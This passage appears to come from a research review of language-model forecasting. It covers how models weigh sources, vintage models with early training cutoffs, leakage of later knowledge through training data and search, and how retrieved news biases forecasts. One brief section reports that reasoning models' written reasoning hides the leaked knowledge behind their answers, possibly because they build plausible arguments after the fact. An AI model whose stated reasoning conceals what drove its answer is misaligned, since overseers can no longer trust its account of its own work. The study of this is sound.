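The experiments conflict less than they seem to. The training text for Krestnikov's models had no information about who had been right before, so a consistent false rule predicted the text as well as the correct one. The training text for Berglund's model included 40 chatbots for which unattributed text agreed with one source. Models seem to learn to weigh sources when their training text contains something that settles earlier disagreements, and otherwise to go mostly by how much text supports each claim, giving somewhat less weight to scattered errors.

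While a treaty is still under negotiation, the training text contains predictions about it but no outcome, so the loss on those articles can't favour the writers who will turn out to be right. But the articles can come from sources the model already knows. In Krasheninnikov's second stage of training, too, nothing checked the new definitions, and absorbing the reliable ones better did not reduce the loss at that stage. The model still absorbed them better because of what it had learned before.

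A model could therefore learn how much weight to give each newspaper from its forecasts about earlier treaties. If a newspaper was right about nine of the last ten, its forecast about the next one deserves more weight than that of a rival that predicted the opposite each time. But the training text has to report what happened to the earlier treaties, and the model has to connect those outcomes with each newspaper's predictions, often in articles published months apart. When a prediction fails and nobody reports the failure, as can happen with a rumoured merger, the model may never learn to give the source less weight.

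It is also unclear whether a model would give more weight to a source's good record or to a larger volume of opposing text. Suppose the reliable newspaper prints one article saying that the governments will sign, and its rival's denial appears in nine others. Counting articles gives a 10% chance of signing. If the nine denials are copies and the newspaper's record is still a good guide, the right answer is 90%. Berglund's sources and Li's newspapers had equal amounts of text on the disputed claims, and Krestnikov varied the amount of text but gave the models no track records to use, so these experiments don't settle the question. None of them asked a model to state the chance of a future event, either.

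## What the training cutoff does to estimates of later events

After two governments sign a treaty or give up on it, people write about the result, and the newer text soon outweighs the old predictions. A model trained years later can then give the right answer without weighing any of the hundred articles written before the result. But if the training cutoff falls during the talks, the model has only those articles and the record of earlier treaties, so its probability reflects what that text alone supports.

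Models learn roughly when their training data ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen base models openings such as "In 1960 there", for years from 1950 to 2050. They looked for the first year in which "is", "are" and "will" had a higher combined probability than "was" and "were". On average, that year was about ten months away from the date the training data ended. A base model therefore treats later years as the future, at least in its grammar.

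### Measuring surprise

Most tests of what such models expect use *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A description with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, and every further bit halves the probability. Longer descriptions have more surprisal simply because they contain more words, so researchers divide by length:

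$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. At 1.2 bits per byte, a 60-character description has a surprisal of 72 bits, which is a probability of about 1 in $4.7 \times 10^{21}$. This is the probability of those exact characters, not of the event they describe. At 1.6 bits per byte, the same description would be about 17 million times less probable, but the lower probability could be due to either the event or the wording.

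### Models trained only on old text

A vintage language model is trained only on text up to some date, which could be 2019 or AD 200. The name comes from Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. Talkie is a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measured its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Average surprisal rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

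Levine and colleagues present this as an early attempt to evaluate how well a model can predict the future. On that reading, text from 1930 still gives some guidance about the 1930s but hardly any about the 1960s, so it can't become much less useful for later decades.

TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff, 1913, and 7.24 billion parameters. Its 54 billion tokens of training text come almost entirely from digitised books in Harvard's library. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. They gave each event's description and year to TypewriterLM, other history models and Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model.

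| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

Across the three centuries before its own cutoff, Llama's surprisal stayed fairly flat and fell slightly for recent decades. This serves as a control, suggesting that twentieth-century events aren't simply harder to describe. Llama's surprisal also rose after 2023, although only 38 of the events were that recent. So surprisal seems to be a good sign of whether a model was trained on text about a period. It is harder to tell whether surprisal also measures the probability the model would have assigned to the events.

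### Unlikely events and unfamiliar words

A model with a 1913 training cutoff could give Indian independence a high probability and still give the sentence "India and Pakistan become independent" a very low one, because nobody had yet coined the name Pakistan.

Vocabulary can have a large effect. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and scored them on matched sentences containing either words of the period or words from after 1918. The largest model's surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, a gap that modern Polish models did not show. TypewriterLM's surprisal rose by only 0.37 bits per byte after its cutoff. If new English words raised surprisal as much as new Polish ones, they could account for that whole rise by making up about an eighth of a description. The comparison is rough because the languages and models differ,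 but by this estimate little of the rise has to come from the events themselves.

Writing style affects a model's probabilities, as vocabulary does. Luo and colleagues used a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending to an everyday scene. Removing the scenes that required modern knowledge hardly changed the scores. But when they rewrote some of the remaining scenes in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found the same problem with long answers. Modern models could do worse than random guessing on them, because they gave modern-sounding answers higher probabilities than authentic ones.

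One remedy is to compare two descriptions that differ only in the outcome. Suppose a model assigns 60 bits to "the governments signed the treaty in March" and 61 bits to "the governments rejected the treaty in March". The contribution of the shared words largely cancels, and the one-bit difference gives odds of two to one in favour of signing. These are still odds about text, so they are subject to reporting bias, but an unfamiliar name no longer makes the event look unlikely.

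Another problem is that the lists contain only events that happened, mostly ones notable enough for a newspaper or an encyclopedia to record. A model that rated every conceivable event as plausible would do well on such a list. To test whether a model can tell events that happened from events that didn't, researchers would also need examples of the latter, such as wars that didn't break out and treaties that nobody signed.

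A smaller rise in surprisal doesn't mean better foresight either. TimeCapsuleLLM has the smallest rise in the table, but mainly because its surprisal was already high for events before its cutoff. When Luo and colleagues asked it about those earlier events, it answered none of the questions correctly by their strict standard, which required the right year and another fact. The chat version of Talkie got 34.5% right.

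### What Talkie wrote about a second world war

The best-known evidence about Talkie's predictions is anecdotal. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the chat version answered "no" when asked whether a second world war was coming, saying that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also described 2026 as an age of railways and steamships, with the crossing between London and New York taking ten days.

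The first answer sounds like a one-sided source from 1930, but it also includes a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe and names China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, less than a year after the cutoff. Talkie can look complacent or prescient depending on which sentence is quoted, so the answer doesn't establish that the model was repeating the dominant framing of its time.

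Talkie gave no probability to score, and a single war couldn't test its calibration anyway. Its "no" also isn't reliable evidence of what text from before 1931 supports. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge Talkie's answers during post-training, and they accept that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. Some later text also got into the training data, giving the model a few details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

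Historians have been harsher. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticizes the announcement for making assertive claims about prediction without the evidence others would need to reproduce the experiment. The complaint about evidence is fair, though Levine and colleagues called the result an early attempt and said they were still developing tests of forecasting.

Keeping later text out of training data is difficult, even for people who try hard. TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, five years after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced the likely source to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The library catalogue had also dated later volumes to 1882. Such leaks seem rare. Under the looser of two standards, no history model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of events after its cutoff. But the models also failed to recall many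 events from before their cutoffs, so the test would have missed some leaks.

### What a decisive test would look like

A better test would start from questions that people were asking at the time. For Talkie, researchers could go through newspapers from late 1930 and list what the writers treated as undecided, such as elections, strikes, bills and mergers. The list would include possible events that never happened, which a modern timeline would leave out. The researchers would ask the model, in the language of the period, how likely each event was, then score its answers against the outcomes. They would also compare the answers with any surviving odds from bookmakers or financial markets of the time.

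Testing whether models repeat the balance of what was written or pool their sources would also require a count of the articles in the training text that took each side. If models repeat the balance, their probabilities should follow this count even on questions where it was a poor guide to the outcome. If training pools sources, their probabilities should be more accurate than the count. Testing the base model and the chat version separately would show how much post-training changed the probabilities.

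The test would need several hundred questions. If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance, the share that happen has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so 100 questions are enough to distinguish a true rate of 70% from 50%, but not from 75%.

Researchers could learn more from this test by putting the same question to a family of models with different cutoffs and watching the estimate change as the cutoffs approach the outcome. Two such families are Ranke-4B, whose 4-billion-parameter models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. He, Lv and colleagues built ChronoGPT to avoid *lookahead bias*, the error that arises when a model used to study a past date has learned from text written later. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), they found that trading on forecasts derived from its analysis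 of financial news worked about as well as trading on those from a much larger Llama model, and concluded that lookahead bias is modest in that setting.

The closest study so far to the decisive test uses company earnings calls. On the prediction market Kalshi, people bet on whether executives will say a particular word on their next call. Vatsal (2026), in *NoLBERT Calls It*, forecast 70,231 of these bets on calls from 2025 and 2026. The model was pretrained on text from 1976 to 1995 and then adapted to calls up to 2023. It improved the Brier score by 2.7% over forecasts based only on how often executives had used the word before, as much as models pretrained on modern text did. Adding its forecast to the market price a week before the call improved the price's Brier score by 2.3%. The price then moved a third of the way towards the model's forecast, which was as far as the outcomes justified.

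This shows that a model with no knowledge of later events can extract information from text that the market hasn't yet priced in. It is weaker evidence about one-sided sources, because the system read the companies' previous calls rather than a public argument about what would happen. The event was also itself a piece of text, so the usual gap between what people write and what happens almost disappears.

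### Why a declared cutoff can mislead

To test how well current models forecast, researchers usually rely on the cutoff date that the developer publishes and test the model on later events. If an outcome leaks into the training data anyway, the result can easily be mistaken for good judgment.

Even a little leakage can noticeably improve a model's score. If leakage gives a model with a Brier score of 0.24 the answers to one question in ten, and it scores a perfect zero on those, its overall score falls to about 0.216. That drop of 0.024 is nearly as large as the improvement Turtel and colleagues got from training on outcomes and combining seven forecasts.

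Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues admit that this doesn't prove the model had seen later text, because newspapers were already discussing a possible November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day.

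The published date may also refer only to pretraining, in which case post-training can add newer facts. The hidden instructions that a company puts before every conversation can also add them. Anthropic's instructions for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the published cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

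The study of verb tenses offers a partial check because it uses the model itself to estimate when its pretraining text ends. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model gives when asked comes from post-training. Before post-training, two Olmo models gave different years in response to different prompts, each with a probability of only about 5%. Afterwards they consistently answered 2023, with a probability above 50%. A model's answer about its cutoff is therefore poor evidence of what its pretraining contained.

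The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model only on questions that have already been settled, including one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can only be "no". Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way.

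### Leakage through search

Many forecasting systems can search the web, and researchers testing them on past questions ask the search engine for pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested this filtering on about 390 settled Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). With its date filter on, Google still returned at least one page with major information from after the date for 71% of the questions, and a page that revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

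The pages that leaked later information often looked harmless. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. It also returned an article from 2016 beside a box of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. A supposedly old timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which strongly implied that none had started by 2024.

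El Lahib and colleagues then had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which a Google search had found a page revealing the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.242 when it saw only pages that didn't leak the answer, hardly better than always answering 50%. Its score was 0.108 when it saw the pages that leaked most. The average effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, since fewer of the answers would have leaked.

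Search results could still hint at later events even if every page containing later facts were removed. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute came up prominently. Those pages may all have been old, but the search engine ranked them with present-day software, and the ranking probably reflected how important the institute became during the pandemic.

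### Telling a model to forget

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow differently worded instructions to ignore everything after a certain date. In the most successful version, the model first restates its supposed cutoff in a sentence, then recalls relevant facts with their dates, and then answers. The hardest questions never mention the later event directly, but their answers depend on it. The table shows how often the models chose the answer that fitted the cutoff.

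| Model | Plain instruction | With step-by-step reasoning | With restating and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 70% |

Restating and recall clearly helped, but even the best version failed on about three in ten questions. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o much worse, perhaps because it brought up the facts the model was supposed to ignore.

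The new prompt appeared to help even more on another test, in which Asai and colleagues asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with pretended cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The success rate rose from 72% with the plain instruction to 90% with the new prompt. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that had merely become more likely to say "no" would also have improved.

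Unlike these tests, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models estimate probabilities for 477 Metaculus questions. Some questions were settled before every model's cutoff and the rest after all the cutoffs. If telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 worked, they should have scored about equally on both groups, as human forecasters did when the questions were new (0.232 and 0.243). The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because people write so much about the outcomes of elections and wars. This may also help explain why He and colleagues found little lookahead bias in stock returns.

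A comparison of two models is strong evidence of leakage. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the later cutoff, scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions settled after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the leakage. In the models trained to reason, nearly 99% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the pretended cutoff, yet their scores showed more leakage than those of the other models. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that training teaches these models to construct a plausible argument for an answer they already have. Another possible explanation is that they remember more outcomes.

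The experiments on tense suggest why instructions work so poorly. Telling a model that it was a different year changed the year it stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7%. A prompt can easily change what a model writes about its own knowledge without changing most of what it learned in pretraining. Researchers who want a trustworthy estimate need either a model whose training text actually ends before the outcome or a question whose outcome nobody knows yet. Live forecasting tournaments have therefore become the usual way to avoid leakage.

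## Does one-sided news at answer time move the estimate?

A model whose training ended before the treaty talks began can still retrieve articles about them, and many of those articles will be one-sided. Their effect is easier to study than that of training text, because researchers know exactly which articles the model retrieved and can ask it the same question without them.

### News raises the forecasts

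*The Corroboration Illusion* made this comparison on 500 questions from ForecastBench, two-thirds originally from Polymarket. Only 15% of the events happened. For each question, a system searched 17.4 million news articles for ones collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. The model rated each article's relevance, condensed the relevant ones into bullet points and made five forecasts, and the system took their median. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the second was Hermes 3, with 8 billion parameters.

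| Forecaster | Mean forecast | Brier score | Part due to the average error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.03 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, with news | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.12 | 0.722 |
| Qwen, with less news and a warning about base rates | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.06 | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.07 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, with news | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.11 | 0.750 |

News made both models slightly better at telling which events would happen but made their Brier scores worse. Qwen's score of 0.250 is what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, and answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127.

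News worsened Qwen's Brier score almost entirely by raising its average forecast. The Brier score is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around that average. With news, Qwen's average forecast was 34 percentage points above the share of events that happened, which adds $0.34^2 \approx 0.12$ to the score. Without news, it was 18 points above, which adds 0.03. Subtracting the average error in each condition from every forecast would give Qwen a score of about 0.127 without news and 0.134 with it.

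Reporting bias would produce a shift in this direction, because a search for articles about a possible event mostly finds articles by people who take the possibility seriously. Together, the third row's warning that most such questions resolve "no" and a stricter limit on the number of articles removed more than half of the increase in the average forecast. Qwen still scored worse than it did with no news.

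Forecasts were also higher when the system kept more articles, averaging 0.20 on questions with none and 0.46 on questions with three to five. Some of this difference may be justified, because the questions were different. Newspapers write more about a treaty that two governments are close to signing than about one that nobody has mentioned for months.

A fairer test compares forecasts on the same questions with and without articles. The researchers had a model write five articles for each question that gave equal weight to developments on either side. The articles raised Qwen's average forecast by 0.04, or by 0.07 with the warning about base rates, and Hermes's by 0.03. All three Brier scores got worse, and Qwen's rose from 0.250 to 0.272. Qwen's average forecast rose from 0.49 to about 0.53, so the articles didn't simply pull forecasts towards 50%.

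Even this test doesn't prove that the models misread the articles. When 85% of events don't happen, an article that gives both sides equal weight is more favourable to "yes" than the facts are. For example, the balanced article about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent mentioned subpoenas and a shortfall in its reserves, and a reader who believed that should have raised their estimate.

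Articles planted to support one outcome shift the forecasts further toward it. Genuine coverage can also mislead a model. Qwen was badly wrong on some questions where the news suggested the wrong outcome, such as one involving a reported letter of apology from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump.

### Which questions gain from news

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) got a much better result from retrieval in *Hindcast*. They gave nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters access to an archive of Reddit posts written before the day a Polymarket question closed. The Brier score improved for eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179.

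The choice of questions explains at least part of the difference. About 83% of the resolved markets in the original pool had ended in "no", but Ye and colleagues selected 216 so that roughly half ended in each outcome. On such a set, an upward shift can improve the score. If a model's average forecast rises from 0.33 to 0.49 and 49% of the events happen, its forecasts are no longer too low on average. The same shift worsened the score when only 15% of the events happened.

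Ye and colleagues also kept only markets with strong evidence. They used an automated check that was given each market's outcome and looked for earlier posts that supported it. This was a sensible way to test whether models can use relevant information, but someone searching for news about an open question can't know in advance whether the coverage is any good. Where the archive held only speculation, Ye and colleagues found that retrieval made forecasts worse.

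The effect of news may also depend on the subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) put 150 questions about events in 2025 to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets. The table shows the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models.

| Field | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
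| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Overall, the models got 382 of 600 answers right without news and 373 with it. Each field has only 25 questions, so the large differences between fields are uncertain. One question changes a model's accuracy in a field by four percentage points, and a model with a true accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about ten points. Averaging over the four models reduces this error only a little, because they all answered the same questions. GPT-5 was the only model that improved overall, from 94 correct answers to 99, and its accuracy didn't fall in any field.

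Karkar and Chopra also give Brier scores, but some of these look impossible. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly without news and had a Brier score of 0.40. A forecast on the right side of 50% costs at most 0.25, and one on the wrong side costs at most 1, so the highest possible score is

$$0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34.$$

The problem probably comes from the confidence field. The models seem to have given their confidence in whichever answer they chose, while the formula uses this number as the chance of "yes". A model that answered "no" with 88% confidence would then be scored as if it had forecast an 88% chance of "yes". The accuracy figures don't have this problem.

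The best-known example of what can go wrong in individual answers is a question from Karkar and Chopra about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. In the full responses they print, the model answers "no" both with and without news, but its chance of "yes" rises from 12% to 42% after it reads headlines saying that such an increase was likely. Karkar and Chopra, however, describe the model as switching from "no" to "yes" because it mistook a rumour for policy.

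Some of that rise was reasonable. Without news, the model treated a tariff of 150% as an extreme step. In the articles, the rate had already reached 125% or, by some accounts, 145%. Tariffs didn't pass 150%, so the news made the forecast less accurate, but a single outcome can't show that 42% was too high.

A question about the stock market is a better example of overreaction. Two days before the deadline, the model gave the S&P 500 a 34% chance of closing above 6,050. After reading that the index was "flirting with 6,000" and that strategists were raising their targets, it increased its estimate to 54%. From 6,000, the index had to gain about 0.8% in two days. If the index typically moves by 1% a day, the chance of that is around 30%.

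News can even change how the model interprets the question. The model first gave a 58% probability that applications to an academic programme called MATS would open in March. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and gets far more coverage. The model treated the question as probably being about the trucking show and lowered its forecast to 35%, but applications did open in March.

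### Relevance, credibility and repetition

If a model pooled its sources well, it would give more weight to a careful newspaper than to an anonymous post, and almost none to a second copy of the same article. Wan, Wallace and Klein ran an early test of how models weigh sources in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), using contentious questions and real web pages that disagreed. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

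The news experiments with Qwen gave a similar result. The researchers labelled identical added articles as coming from major wire services, obscure websites or the outlets most common in their collection, and the average effect on the forecast differed by no more than 0.003. One possible reason is that the system condensed every article into bullet points before the model made its forecast, which may have removed the publisher's name and left the model unable to consider the source's credibility.

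Models do respond to a source's name when it is one of the few things separating two claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, 13 open models read two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product, and had to choose between them. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), an earlier test on questions with known answers, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when the supporting evidence came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post.

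But repetition easily overrode this preference. When *Whose Facts Win?* set one table from a government agency against two copies of a table from social media, all 13 models favoured the social media version.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it | Which version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, from two different users | 34 points | Social media |
| Two copies, from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
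| One copy, naming two users | 6 points | Government |

The models responded strongly to a second copy from the same user and only weakly to a second user. A careful reader would do almost the opposite, because a second user might have independent knowledge, whereas a second copy adds nothing. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced its effect, but usually not by enough to restore the preference for the government.

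This result is the best support so far for the view that models repeat the balance of the text, at least when the text is in the prompt. The training experiments left open whether one article from a reliable newspaper could outweigh nine copies of its rival's denial. In these prompts, two copies of a claim were enough to outweigh the more trusted source. But the test forced a choice between equally plausible claims, and the models had no record of either source's past accuracy.

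The same researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and the model kept most of its original preference for institutional sources. Developers can also remove duplicates before the model sees them, but separate rewrites of the same wire story by ten newspapers are harder to detect than exact copies.

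### How much hearsay counts

A good forecaster should also distinguish between a fact and a report of what somebody said. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models do this in 15 *configurations*, each a model with particular settings. The models first estimated the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, then estimated it again after reading a sentence that supported or undermined it. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In Jhang's illustration, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water festival nearby should weaken that conclusion.

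Stated facts moved the estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15 configurations, hearsay moved them by 2.0 to 8.9 points less, but still had 63–89% of the effect of a stated fact. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, showed no clear difference between hearsay and stated facts.

Whether that shift is too large depends on how reliable the speaker is. Suppose learning a fact would move an estimate by 25 points, and a report of it is true with probability $r$ and otherwise tells us nothing. The report should then move the estimate by $25r$ points, so a 20-point move is right only if the anonymous speaker is reliable 80% of the time. That might be reasonable for a remark about a street scene, but it is much too high for merger rumours if only one in ten comes true. Jhang's material has no correct probabilities, so it can't show how much a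 model should discount such reports.

The averages also hide a difference between supporting and opposing hearsay. The table shows how many points each kind of sentence moved the estimate.

| Model | Supporting fact | Opposing fact | Supporting hearsay | Opposing hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | +23.3 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | +24.0 | −13.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +26.9 | −26.4 | +25.5 | −19.6 |
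| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | +27.9 | −28.7 | +24.9 | −23.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | +4.7 | −25.7 |

The newer commercial models discounted opposing hearsay more than supporting hearsay. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the effects of one supporting and one opposing fact add up to just over one point, but when the same two statements are presented as hearsay, their effects add up to nearly seven points in favour. If rumours about real events work the same way, an even mix of supporting and opposing rumours would push forecasts up. This is speculative, because Jhang noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, never gave a model both sentences together, and found the reverse in OLMo.

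### Evidence on both sides

Contradictory evidence barely lowered GPT-4o's confidence when Kim and colleagues tested it on school-level science questions. Its average stated confidence was 93% with no evidence and 99% with a passage that supported the right answer. When they added sentences contradicting half of that passage, its confidence was still 98%. It answered 91% of these questions correctly, so its high confidence was mostly justified, presumably because it had learned the science in training. When every sentence in the passage was false, its accuracy was 68% but its confidence only fell to 88%.

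Forecasting questions are harder, because the model can't rely on already knowing the answer. The closest test on recent models is *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), which uses the contentious questions that Wan and colleagues collected. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting passages and split the models' answers into individual claims. They counted a claim as conflicted if at least one passage supported it and another contradicted it. If a claim acknowledged the disagreement, passages on both sides counted as support, so a careful answer would have few conflicted claims.

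The models read two-sided evidence but wrote many one-sided sentences about it. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were conflicted, and asking the models for a balanced answer changed this by less than two percentage points in either direction.

The study measured claims rather than probabilities, but a forecasting model usually writes an argument before it gives a number. Dai and colleagues found that a model's own rationale could push its token probability close to 0 or 1. If the rationale leaves out half the evidence, the forecast may reflect only the other half.

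### Do models move too much or too little?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models they tested respond too weakly to new evidence, whereas the main problem so far has seemed to be that news moves forecasts too easily. In their test, EvolveCast, they asked six small models Metaculus questions before and after showing them a news item, and compared each change with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period. The models' stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed put when the crowd's did, in only 22–35% of cases. Even adding the crowd's own forecast to the prompt brought no measurable improvement.

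Part of the disagreement with the crowd may come from the scale. The models answered with a whole number from 1 to 10, while Yuan and colleagues counted any change in the crowd's forecast as a movement. If the crowd went from 60% to 61% and the model stayed at 6, they counted a mismatch. When the researchers instead asked the models whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

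The evidence on the *size* of the updates is also indirect. Yuan and colleagues measured the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's. If the crowd moves up by 10 points, a model that doesn't move and a model that moves up by 20 have the same squared error. Jhang points out that the study never directly compares how far models and people moved.

Still, both findings could be right, because a model can respond too strongly to the presence of news while giving too little weight to its content. Suppose a model gives each of two treaties a 20% chance of being signed. It then reads good news about the first, which justifies 50%, and bad news about the second, which justifies 5%. If it raises the first forecast only to 40% and raises the second to 30%, its average forecast has risen by 15 points when the evidence justified 7.5, but the gap between the two forecasts is 10 points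 when it should be 45.

Qwen's results with retrieved news are similar. Its average forecast rose by 16 points but its AUC by only 0.015, so the articles raised forecasts for events that didn't happen almost as much as for those that did. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models every news item since the question opened. The larger models agreed with the crowd less. In the up-or-down version of the test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd's forecast hadn't moved, compared with 221 when it saw only the latest item.

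The amount of text also matters. In their main test, Yuan and colleagues showed the models one short news item at a time, while the system in *The Corroboration Illusion* could supply summaries of up to ten articles. A single headline may be too little to move a model far, whereas ten summaries that all discuss the same possibility could make it seem much more likely. To separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of the side it supports, researchers would have to vary the number of articles and their side on the same questions, and score the forecasts against outcomes.

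### Current models and the choice of search engine

Most of these models are small or a year or more old, and stronger models may read the news more carefully. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested four current models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. Starting in September 2026, they saved results from four commercial search services every two days while the questions were open. Once the outcomes were known, every model read the same saved pages, so later information couldn't leak in through the search.

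Their setup removed several of the problems described above. They merged near-duplicate pages and hid pages that showed the question's market price. The planned searches also covered how often similar events happen and why the likely outcome might not happen, so the results should have been less one-sided than what a simple search for the event would return. They left out questions with a market price below 10% or above 90%, which would exclude many of the long shots for which an upward shift hurts accuracy most.

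All four models still forecast less accurately than the market. In the cases where the gap was largest, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of it to public information the model hadn't seen as to information it had misread.

The articles the models saw depended heavily on the search service. Even with the same initial queries, any two services returned mostly different pages. Switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. For comparison, the markets' initial prices scored only 0.035 better than a constant forecast of 50%.

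## Do good forecasting scores show judgment or a copied consensus?

Some AI systems now score about as well as the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, but the benchmark's prompts usually include the market price. A system can score well by repeating the traders' estimate, even if it could not have reached that estimate on its own.

### Market questions, dataset questions and the Brier Index

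Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Software generates half of them, the *dataset questions*, from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The other half, the *market questions*, come from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people are already betting on the event or forecasting it. The prompt for a market question includes the site's price or crowd forecast from ten days before the forecast is due. ("Price" covers both below.)

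Since March 2026, the leaderboard has reported accuracy as a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

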